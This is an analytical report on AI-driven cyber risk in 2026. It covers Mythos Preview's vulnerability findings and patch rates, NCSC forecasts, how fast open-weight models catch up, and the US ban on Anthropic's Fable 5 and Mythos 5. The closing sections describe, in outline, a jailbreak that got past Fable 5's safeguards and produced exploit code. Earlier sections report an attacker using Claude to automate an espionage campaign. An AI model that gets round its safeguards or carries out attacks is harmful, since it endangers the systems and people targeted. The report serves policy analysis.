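About nine in ten of the flaws that people checked were real, a good result for an automated search. The model's severity ratings were less reliable, and more than a third of the flaws it had rated as serious turned out to be milder or not real. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the ratings clearly did worse in the larger sample.

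Some journalists confused these numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* reported that makers had patched only 14% of the "10,000+" critical discoveries. The 14% is 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that maintainers had been told about, which are separate from the partners' ten thousand. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* compared 97 patches with 23,019 flaws of every severity, most of which no human had yet checked. Anthropic had reported 1,596 to maintainers, so the fairer patch rate is about 6%.

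Even 6% is low. Anthropic pointed out that software makers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, that most of that time remained, and that its count missed some patches. But it also conceded that there was a bottleneck. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, maintainers were already dealing with worthless AI-written reports, and some had asked the company to slow down. The bottleneck seems to have been the larger problem, since by 2 November Anthropic (2026) had counted only 629 patches from 5,087 reports, or about 12%.

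So the model had made finding flaws much faster but had done little to help volunteers fix them faster. Companies repaired their own code more quickly because they didn't have to ask a volunteer to do it. In three weeks, users of Claude Security, an Anthropic product built on a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

Schneier found something "fishy" in Anthropic's data and objected that the company was asking people to trust it. His objection is fair for the figure of ten thousand. Calling a product dangerously capable also advertises it, and Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". The open-source figures are better supported because six outside security firms did most of the checking, though Anthropic had hired them.

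NCSC New Zealand, one of the six signatory agencies, stated as fact in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that Mythos had "already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities". The document closely follows the language of Anthropic's announcement and cites no test of its own, so it adds no new evidence. AISI's staff, by contrast, ran the model themselves.

*The Defenders Window*, a threat report by the consultancy LRQA, contrasted Glasswing, then open to roughly 50 firms, with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, open to thousands of defenders whose identities OpenAI had verified. Wider access helps the ordinary security teams that Glasswing left out, but it also gives impostors more chances to get in. LRQA added that skilled people using public models might get much closer to the top tier than the publicity implied, which fits what the British government teams found. OpenAI was also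 funding its own search for flaws, called Daybreak.

Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which had matched the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's network, and that no catastrophe had followed. This is some evidence against predictions of disaster within weeks. It is weaker evidence against a warning about months, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and many break-ins are discovered long afterwards.

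### What attackers had already done

Six weeks before the statement, Google reported the clearest criminal case, which was also the first of its kind it had seen. Its threat intelligence staff had found a criminal group preparing to use a zero-day vulnerability in a mass attack. They had "high confidence" that the group had "likely" used an AI model to find the flaw and build the exploit, according to *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says* (Pan, 2026).

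The flaw was in a widely used open-source tool for managing computers, and it let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the second check that many systems make after a password. Google said it had caught the group before mass exploitation began, according to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026). Google could not identify the AI model involved but did not think it was its own model, Gemini. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* described the flaw as a logic error in which the program trusted something it should have checked. Older automated tools tend to miss such errors because nothing crashes, so the case fits what Anthropic's researchers had written about the strengths of the newer models.

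Several outlets covered the case, and the OECD entered it in its register of AI incidents as *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026). All of them relied on Google for their information. Google withheld the name of the affected tool, so nobody outside the company could examine the flaw and judge whether an AI had found it.

An older and larger case involved espionage. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that an attacker had used Claude to break a complicated operation into small pieces and automate 80–90% of the work, according to a summary in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale campaign of its kind. An AI company is well placed to detect such attacks because the attacker's requests pass through its computers, but again the public has only the company's word. The percentage also doesn't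 show how much control people had, since they may have made every important decision while doing only a tenth of the work.

Both cases mostly fit a forecast Britain's NCSC made in May 2025. It expected AI to improve attackers' existing methods rather than create new ones, and spying and bypassing a login check are both old aims. It also thought that only highly capable states would soon get the full benefit in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial or open-source models. The criminals' zero-day vulnerability fits the forecast less well, because the group had apparently got part of a specialist's skill from a model.

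Neither case shows what an attacker could do with a model as strong as Mythos Preview. The espionage campaign came months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and nobody has named the model in Google's case. The agency heads were right that adversaries were "already using AI", but at least some of them were using weaker models than the ones AISI had tested that spring. Restricted access was keeping the strongest models from most attackers, but The Next Web reported that unauthorised users had already got into Mythos once.

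## What does "months, not years" mean?

The agency heads contrasted months with years twice, each time about something different. On the first page of the statement, they predicted that frontier AI models would transform attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." On the last page, they wrote that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". Journalists soon drew further claims from these words.

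### Which readings does the text support?

The text directly supports two of the five readings in circulation. The first-page sentence most naturally means that AI will transform hacking and defence within months. That is still imprecise, because a transformation could begin within months and take years to finish. The agency heads also set no upper limit. Taken literally, "not years" excludes only a wait of two years or more, so a transformation in early 2028 would still fit. Most executives would probably take the phrase to mean something closer to "within a year".

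The sentence on the last page is easier to defend, since it needs only examples of beliefs about risk that quickly became outdated, and some already existed. After only three months, for instance, AISI had to shorten its estimate of how long models' hacking skills took to double.

The heads attributed this to the pace of frontier AI development. In its summary of the statement, the Australian centre instead said the reason was that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. The two don't always happen together, since a laboratory can announce a much stronger model without any attacker getting faster that month.

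A third reading is that "months" refers to the time until the public can use such models. CyberScoop reported that models capable of wreaking havoc were "months away" from being publicly available, and that the agencies expected this within the year. The statement does not contain the words "months away" or mention public release. The closest the agency heads came was writing that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors", which is about the present. Fable 5 was also an awkward example for CyberScoop to use, because Anthropic had released it to the public on 9 June and withdrawn it three days later. The public had never had access to a model of that strength without strong safeguards.

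CyberScoop may still have been right about what worried the agencies. Unnamed officials said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency. That is a concern about how far an ability will spread, regardless of what the six heads wrote.

A fourth reading treats the months as time left to prepare. iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says* described "the timeline to act" as months. The statement supports the urgency but not the delay, since the heads told leaders to act now and wrote that AI "is already here". A board that took "months" as a deadline might leave the matter until its autumn meeting.

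The warning's text contradicts the fifth reading. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* puts the attacks in the future in its headline, but the agency heads wrote that adversaries "are already using AI". The article quotes that sentence further down.

### Four dates that are easy to confuse

These readings differ mainly over what is supposed to happen within months. Any new hacking ability has four dates:

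- **It exists** once one model has it, even if the developer lets nobody else use that model.
- **It spreads** once people the developer did not choose can get it, for example by downloading a rival's model.
- **Attackers use it routinely** once it is an ordinary part of their work.
- **Serious harm follows** once attacks succeed that would otherwise have failed, and hospitals or power companies stop working as a result.

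Claude Mythos Preview had the ability by 7 April 2026 at the latest. NCSC New Zealand wrote about the model's discoveries in the past tense but described the danger as still to come, saying malicious actors "will also be able to" use such discoveries at greater speed and scale.

Different people control the length of the gap before each date. AI developers decide what to release and how well to guard it. Attackers decide whether a new tool is worth learning when the old ones still work, and the organisations they attack decide how quickly to patch. Fast progress in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how long the later gaps will last.

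The dates need not come in order, either. One group with a stolen model could cause a disaster long before most criminals change how they work. Attackers could also use AI every day and achieve little more than before, because defenders had kept up.

People also confuse the date a flaw is disclosed with the date attackers use it. After a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI models had "started to materialize". But a disclosure shows only that somebody found a flaw, and Lambert went on to describe the strain on emergency responders as "the system working".

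The statement's main forecast is about the first date. The agency heads wrote about transforming "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities", meaning what people are able to do, and gave no date for any rise in attacks. Britain's NCSC is the best source for forecasts about the later dates.

### Britain's probability scale

The NCSC takes its likelihood phrases from the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official who sets standards for British intelligence analysts.

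| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% or less |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the probability is 78% has to choose the range above or below it. "Realistic possibility" is the phrase most likely to mislead, because it can sound like "unlikely" when it means nearly even odds. "Highly likely" is weaker than it sounds. If the NCSC makes ten such judgements and its analysts are well calibrated, one or two of the events should not happen.

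### The forecasts of 2024 and 2025

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the NCSC in January 2024, predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the period to 2025, mostly by improving existing methods. The NCSC expected AI to give the most help to unskilled criminals writing deceptive messages. It thought that finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits would still depend on human experts in the near term, and that more advanced uses of AI were "unlikely to be realised before 2025".

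In making that forecast, the analysts explicitly assumed no "significant breakthrough in transformative AI", and warned that one could change the outlook for zero-day exploits in particular. They also expected better models to become widely available, and saw a realistic possibility that expertise and money would matter less as that happened.

They proposed treating more numerous, complex and damaging attacks as a sign that attackers had learned to use AI well. This is a poor test by itself, because attacks can increase for many reasons, such as a war or a rise in the price of stolen data.

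The next assessment came in May 2025 and looked ahead to 2027. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. In about fifteen months, the NCSC's main concern had moved from deceptive messages to software flaws. It now thought the most significant development would highly likely be AI that helps people find vulnerabilities and build exploits. This change is decent support for the claim that assumptions go out of date quickly, if not quite in "months, not years".

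The 2025 analysts thought it highly likely that AI hacking tools would reach a wider range of states and other groups. They also thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would work on bypassing the safeguards of commercial models and sell the result as a service. They saw only a remote chance (5% or less on the yardstick) that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, so they expected attackers' tools to spread well before every defender had AI to counter them.

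They also wrote, "Technical surprise is likely." They judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027, but within a year AISI had seen a model take over a simulated company network unaided. That result casts some doubt on the forecast but doesn't refute it, because the simulated network was an easier target than a real one.

### The forecasts for 2028

Richard Horne moved the timeframe to 2028 in a lecture on 17 June 2026. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reported his forecast that by that year attackers would likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure. RUSI also reported the forecast as "likely", which leaves a 25–45% chance that it won't happen by 2028, while Infosecurity Magazine reported it as "highly likely", which leaves only a 10–20%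 chance.

Horne was describing a future in which attackers do familiar things much more often. An industry commentator quoted by Professional Security emphasised this point, arguing that AI would also discover new flaws but that this was "not where most organisations will be hurt first". Horne also said that vulnerabilities tolerated today "will be exploited in conflict tomorrow". If some states are saving their best access for a war, when serious harm occurs depends on politics as well as on AI, and nobody can determine it by testing a model.

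In November the agency published its annual review and a new assessment, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which makes projections to 2028. In the review, the agency judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. It judged it equally likely that by then China, Russia and other states "will routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The agency still expected attackers to use AI more for scaling up existing techniques than for finding new vulnerabilities (Burrows, 2026, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*).

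| Forecast | What would happen | Which date | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | More attacks, with more impact, within two years | Harm | Almost certain |
| NCSC, May 2025 | More states and other groups get AI hacking tools, to 2027 | Spread | Highly likely |
| NCSC, May 2025 | AI tools make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, by 2027 | Use | Almost certain |
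| Horne, 17 June 2026 | Exploitation at scale in infrastructure's legacy technology, by 2028 | Routine use | Likely or highly likely |
| The statement, 22 June 2026 | AI transforms attack and defence capabilities, in "months" | Existence | None given |
| NCSC, November 2026 | States use AI routinely in cyber operations, by 2028 | Routine use | Highly likely |
| NCSC, November 2026 | A ransomware attack on infrastructure uses AI-powered malware, by 2028 | Use, possibly harm | Highly likely |

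The last row is a lower bar than it looks. A single attack would satisfy it, and the attack would not have to succeed.

### Do "months" and "by 2028" conflict?

Horne gave the 2028 forecast on a Wednesday and published the statement the following Monday, so he presumably saw no contradiction between them. The two forecasts are mostly compatible, because a model can have an ability in 2026 that attackers use at scale only in 2028. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Horne said in the lecture that frontier models were already effective at finding old flaws in code, and predicted that attackers would increasingly automate.

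"By 2028" is also a limit, not an estimate of when the attacks will start. An attack in August 2026 would have fulfilled the forecast just as much as one in December 2027. The NCSC's three assessments ran to 2025, 2027 and 2028, each covering the next one to three years, so the year probably reflects how far ahead its analysts usually look.

The two periods are also closer than they sound. The start of 2028 is about eighteen months after the statement, and the end of 2028 is thirty months after it. The agency seems to have meant a date in between, because its November announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), warned of AI-powered attacks on infrastructure "within two years", or by November 2028.

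Horne continued to use both horizons. Launching the annual review, Horne warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Martin (2026) reported this as a warning about the coming months in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. "Real prospect" is not on the yardstick, so readers cannot convert it into a probability. The title of the agency's December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), is again a claim about what AI can do.

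The two forecasts differ mainly in confidence. The six heads wrote about transformation without hedging, while on RUSI's account Horne's own analysts saw up to a 45% chance that large-scale exploitation would not arrive by 2028. The forecasts would directly contradict each other only if "transforming" capabilities meant changing what attackers do in practice. In that case, the heads expected within months what the NCSC had just predicted would take at least a year and a half.

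This matters to anyone planning a slow and expensive repair. Suppose a water company decided in July 2026 to replace an old control system, and the work took eighteen months. The new system would be ready around the start of 2028, roughly in time for the danger that Horne described. If the company believed that attackers would have the new abilities by Christmas, it would have to isolate the old system from the internet at once and replace it later. A sensible company would isolate the system at once anyway, because doing so is cheap compared with replacing it and is worthwhile whichever forecast is right.

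### How a restricted ability spreads

The strongest argument for a short timeline is that new abilities tend to spread from one AI developer to others. When a leading company announces a new ability, others learn that it is possible, hire people who know how to build it, and train their own models. Some release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot then withdraw access, users can remove the safeguards, and no company sees their requests or can report an attack in progress. Restricting the first model therefore protects organisations only until an equally capable open-weight model comes out.

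CyberScoop put that delay at six to eight months, without giving a source. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives better evidence of a similar delay in hacking. On Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If CyberScoop's estimate of six to eight months held, anyone could download a model with similar abilities at some point between 7 October and 7 December 2026. That is three and a half to five and a half months after 22 June, which fits "The timeline is not years, it is months" very well. The phrase may have come from this reasoning, although the agency heads never made the argument themselves.

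The answer depends heavily on which estimate one uses.

| Estimated lag | Source | When Mythos Preview's level becomes downloadable |
|---|---|---|
| 4–7 months | AISI, for one open-weight model | August to November 2026 |
| 6–7 months | Barry, cyber tests | October to November 2026 |
| 6–8 months | CyberScoop, no source given | October to December 2026 |

The lag may have been shorter for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A 93-day lag from 7 April would end on 9 July, but that assumes hacking skills spread as quickly as general ones, and Barry's result suggests they spread more slowly.

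All of these calculations treat Mythos Preview as an ordinary step forward, which it probably was not. Epoch estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. If open-weight models kept improving at a steady pace, six to seven months behind that trend, they would match it in thirteen or fourteen months, in May or June 2027. With Epoch's range of 3 to 13 months ahead of trend, the date could fall anywhere between January and December 2027. The calculation is rough, but it shows that October was nearer the early end of the dates consistent with the evidence.

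### What could shorten or lengthen the lag?

Developers can catch up with a better model sooner through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers and saves years of research. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of doing this with thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges with Claude, according to Axios. Distillation requires access to the better model, and a few hundred organisations at most had access to Mythos Preview, so a rival would have found it much harder to copy than a public model.

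Attackers may not need to wait for another model as capable as Mythos. The Japanese company Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra, which passes work between publicly available models, and claimed that the combination performed as well as Mythos. If that is true for hacking, Mythos-level hacking ability could spread without anyone training a new frontier model. Criminals could also get past the safeguards on a commercial model, or steal access to a restricted one.

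Several things could lengthen the lag. Developers of open-weight models may decide that models with strong hacking skills are too dangerous to release. American companies may show less of their best work, which would give rivals less to imitate. Axios reported that after the June directive, these companies were wondering whether working at the frontier was worth the risk. Running a very large model also takes expensive computers, though an attacker can rent them.

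A downloadable model can also match a frontier model's test score without matching its overall ability. An attacker who downloads it still has to build the software that lets it run tools and recover from mistakes, and needs some skill to judge the results. These requirements delay routine use even when the model becomes available as soon as predicted.

Ric Derbyshire, a researcher at Orange Cyberdefense, nevertheless thought the spread of open-weight models mattered as much as what states did with the best models. In comments on Horne's lecture published by Professional Security, he said open-weight models would give "a much broader range of adversaries" abilities that had belonged to well-funded groups. A small firm therefore has good reason to care when such models become available to download, even if no foreign intelligence service is interested in the firm.

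### How far behind was China?

Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the US House Homeland Security Committee, gave the shortest estimate. He told CyberScoop that China was "just months, if not now weeks" from matching American frontier AI, and said the committee had repeatedly heard this in briefings and hearings with industry leaders. President Trump, however, had told Axios that "we're beating China by a lot".

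Some evidence from June seemed to support Garbarino. Axios reported that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.5, and that the Chinese model cost about one fifth as much to run. GPT-5.5 had done as well as the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network, so a Chinese model that truly matched GPT-5.5 would have been very close to the frontier in hacking.

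But the ranking was general, and the other result Axios cited was for building websites. On Epoch's cyber tests, the later GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind. So for models that outsiders can test, "months" was right, not "weeks". Axios went beyond the evidence when it described the abilities worrying the Five Eyes as "already loose, downloadable and impossible to recall".

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told Axios that the Chinese might well "have things privately that are really, really good", and called it arrogant to assume that Americans must have the best. No public test can settle whether he is right. The idea is reasonable, since American companies had themselves kept strong models private, but Stamos offered it only as a possibility.

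A secret Chinese model would also pose a different threat from a downloadable one, because it would give the ability to a state but not to criminal gangs. The NCSC judged in November that China is the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and highly likely has the intent to do so. A power company would therefore have reason to worry about such a model immediately, while a small retailer would be in more danger from the open-weight models that came later.

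## Why had the United States just blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models?

When the six agency heads published the statement on 22 June, no Anthropic customer could use the company's two newest models. Ten days earlier the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, and the company had switched both off for everyone. The order, which lasted eighteen days, made no exception for Britons, Canadians, Australians or New Zealanders, so Anthropic would have needed a US licence to let four of the six signatory agencies use either model.

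Officials acted after learning that researchers at another company had got past Fable 5's safeguards. People still disagree about whether the findings justified a ban, because the government did not publish its own assessment of them.

### Ten days from a voluntary scheme to a ban

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The first half is about defence. Trump gave departments 30 days to act on protecting the government's computers, and told CISA to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. CISA issued its directive on faster patching eight days later. Trump also told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, CISA, and AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that volunteer to join. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate who scans which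 software for vulnerabilities, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches go out first. Vulnerabilities found by Anthropic had been piling up at those steps since April.

The second half of the order deals with new models. The NSA's director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models", partly on the basis of a classified test of hacking ability. Their developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described this as 30 days before general release, but the order's wording also puts the government ahead of those partners. Trump added that nothing in this part authorised compulsory licensing of AI models.

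Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is the public version, and when a user asks it about certain topics in hacking or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

Accounts differ on whether the government approved of the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Both accounts could be true if the request came after 9 June. That would fit a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive,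 Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily (cited in Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

A report from Amazon changed the situation in those few days. Its researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised this with senior officials, including the Treasury secretary, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to want the company's best product off the market.

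The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off all of them.

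Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. These should have included Claude Mythos Preview, which was only modestly weaker than Mythos 5. Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview since April, so the ban probably affected them less than ordinary customers, who had never had another model as good as Fable 5.

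### How the ban ended

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in Washington on 15 June. By then more than 80 cyber security executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

The British government asked for an exemption. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and officials indicated that any relaxation would more likely apply to everyone. Britain had a practical reason to ask, because AISI had lost access to the models while it was testing them, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. Before the release, AISI and other bodies had also helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards.

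On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The most important question for the dispute was whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

The agency heads published their statement four days later, while talks continued. On 26 June, Lutnick partly eased the block. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Bove put the number of partners at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explained that the exemption also covered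 those partners' foreign employees, so for a few days a British engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 while the British government's testers could not.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
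| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners to follow |

Some foreign partners had to wait for Mythos 5. The European Union's cyber security agency began testing it only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

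### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for something. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to American sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department does not publish these letters, but the one to Anthropic became public because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

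The procedure is fast because few people have to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed the letter and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). By contrast, the State, Defense and Energy departments all review a company's application for an export licence.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that section. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

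The second ground does not easily justify a ban that includes Britons. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking skills gave the fear of foreign military intelligence "a factual basis in public record", but knew of no earlier case in which Commerce had used this ground against all foreigners. The regulation does cover "diversion", and a worldwide rule makes it harder for a Russian agency to use the model through a front company in London. But the usual approach would have been a rule aimed at the listed countries and their known fronts.

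It is even harder to say what Anthropic was exporting. If a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a contract, the request travels to a data centre, the model runs there, and text comes back. The customer never receives the model's parameters or source code.

If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian visitor, US law treats that as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export", even though nothing has crossed a border. But in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that letting people use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown pointed out that the opinions were still on the department's website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that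 power.

Commerce could reply that distillation makes a model different, because someone who collects enough of its answers gets part of the technology without seeing the parameters. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, finds this reply weak because existing rules do not count a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. The comparison is reasonable but may understate the problem, since Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models on a large scale. Still, distillation takes an enormous number of queries, so it is a reason to stop mass querying but would hardly justify stopping one Canadian with a contract.

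Not all lawyers thought the order was unlawful. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal authority "plausible" and the facts "murky" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He has also suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to build a controlled product. That would avoid the problem of what was revealed, since users see the answers. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at Commerce, thought the letter was so poorly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

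On 23 June, the day after the statement, an Anthropic customer called Legion LegalTech sued the government in Washington, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion is a Californian company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. Anthropic did not join the case. Legion dropped it after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a note by its lawyers, Spencer Fane. The case left open whether Commerce can impose controls through such a letter.

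### The government's reasons

The letter itself gave Anthropic no specific reason for the ban, and officials explained it in several ways afterwards.

The official who spoke to Axios on 12 June gave the fullest account. The official said that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration, and that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, possibly within a few weeks. Two days later a senior official blamed Anthropic's behaviour. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that the company's response to the concerns had damaged the government's trust. In July, Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked who had done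 it, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

These reasons are compatible, but each calls for a different remedy. If the problem was a jailbreak, better safeguards would fix it. If the problem was weaknesses in the government's own computers, better safeguards on one model would help only a little, because other models were improving too. If the problem was Anthropic's attitude, the company could fix it by cooperating more, whatever the state of its software.

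Some observers suspected that the administration blocked access because of a grudge against Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, could not tell whether the June ban was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery", according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

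The government's treatment of OpenAI makes it less likely that a grudge against Anthropic was the only reason for the block. On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. But only Anthropic is known to have received a letter threatening prosecution.

Anthropic's own conduct also supported the government's argument. The company had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities, and Fable 5 was safe to sell only if its safeguards held. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* said that if people could easily jailbreak Fable 5, it might present national security risks serious enough that they would justify intervention in any other industry. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as "a munition" should expect a government to believe it.

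### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic disputed the word "easily". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the most detailed public account of the Amazon report. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. If that is right, a foreign spy locked out of Fable 5 could have got the same results from a model the US government had not restricted, such as Kimi K2.7.

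An outside researcher who reviewed the findings agreed they were unremarkable, calling them "questions normal defenders would ask AI", according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

Anthropic's comparison shows that these particular flaws were easy to find, but it does not by itself show that the same technique would have failed on harder ones, where Fable 5's extra skill would matter. Anthropic says that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Both claims may well be true, but outsiders could not check the first because they did not have the Amazon report.

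Anthropic's description also became less mild over time. On 12 June it said a demonstration had found a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Its 30 June post also mentioned the exploit code. Anthropic later classed exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5's safeguards should block. Any model could write the exploit, so it probably gave an attacker nothing new, but in that one case the safeguards had let through something worse than a harmless question about code.

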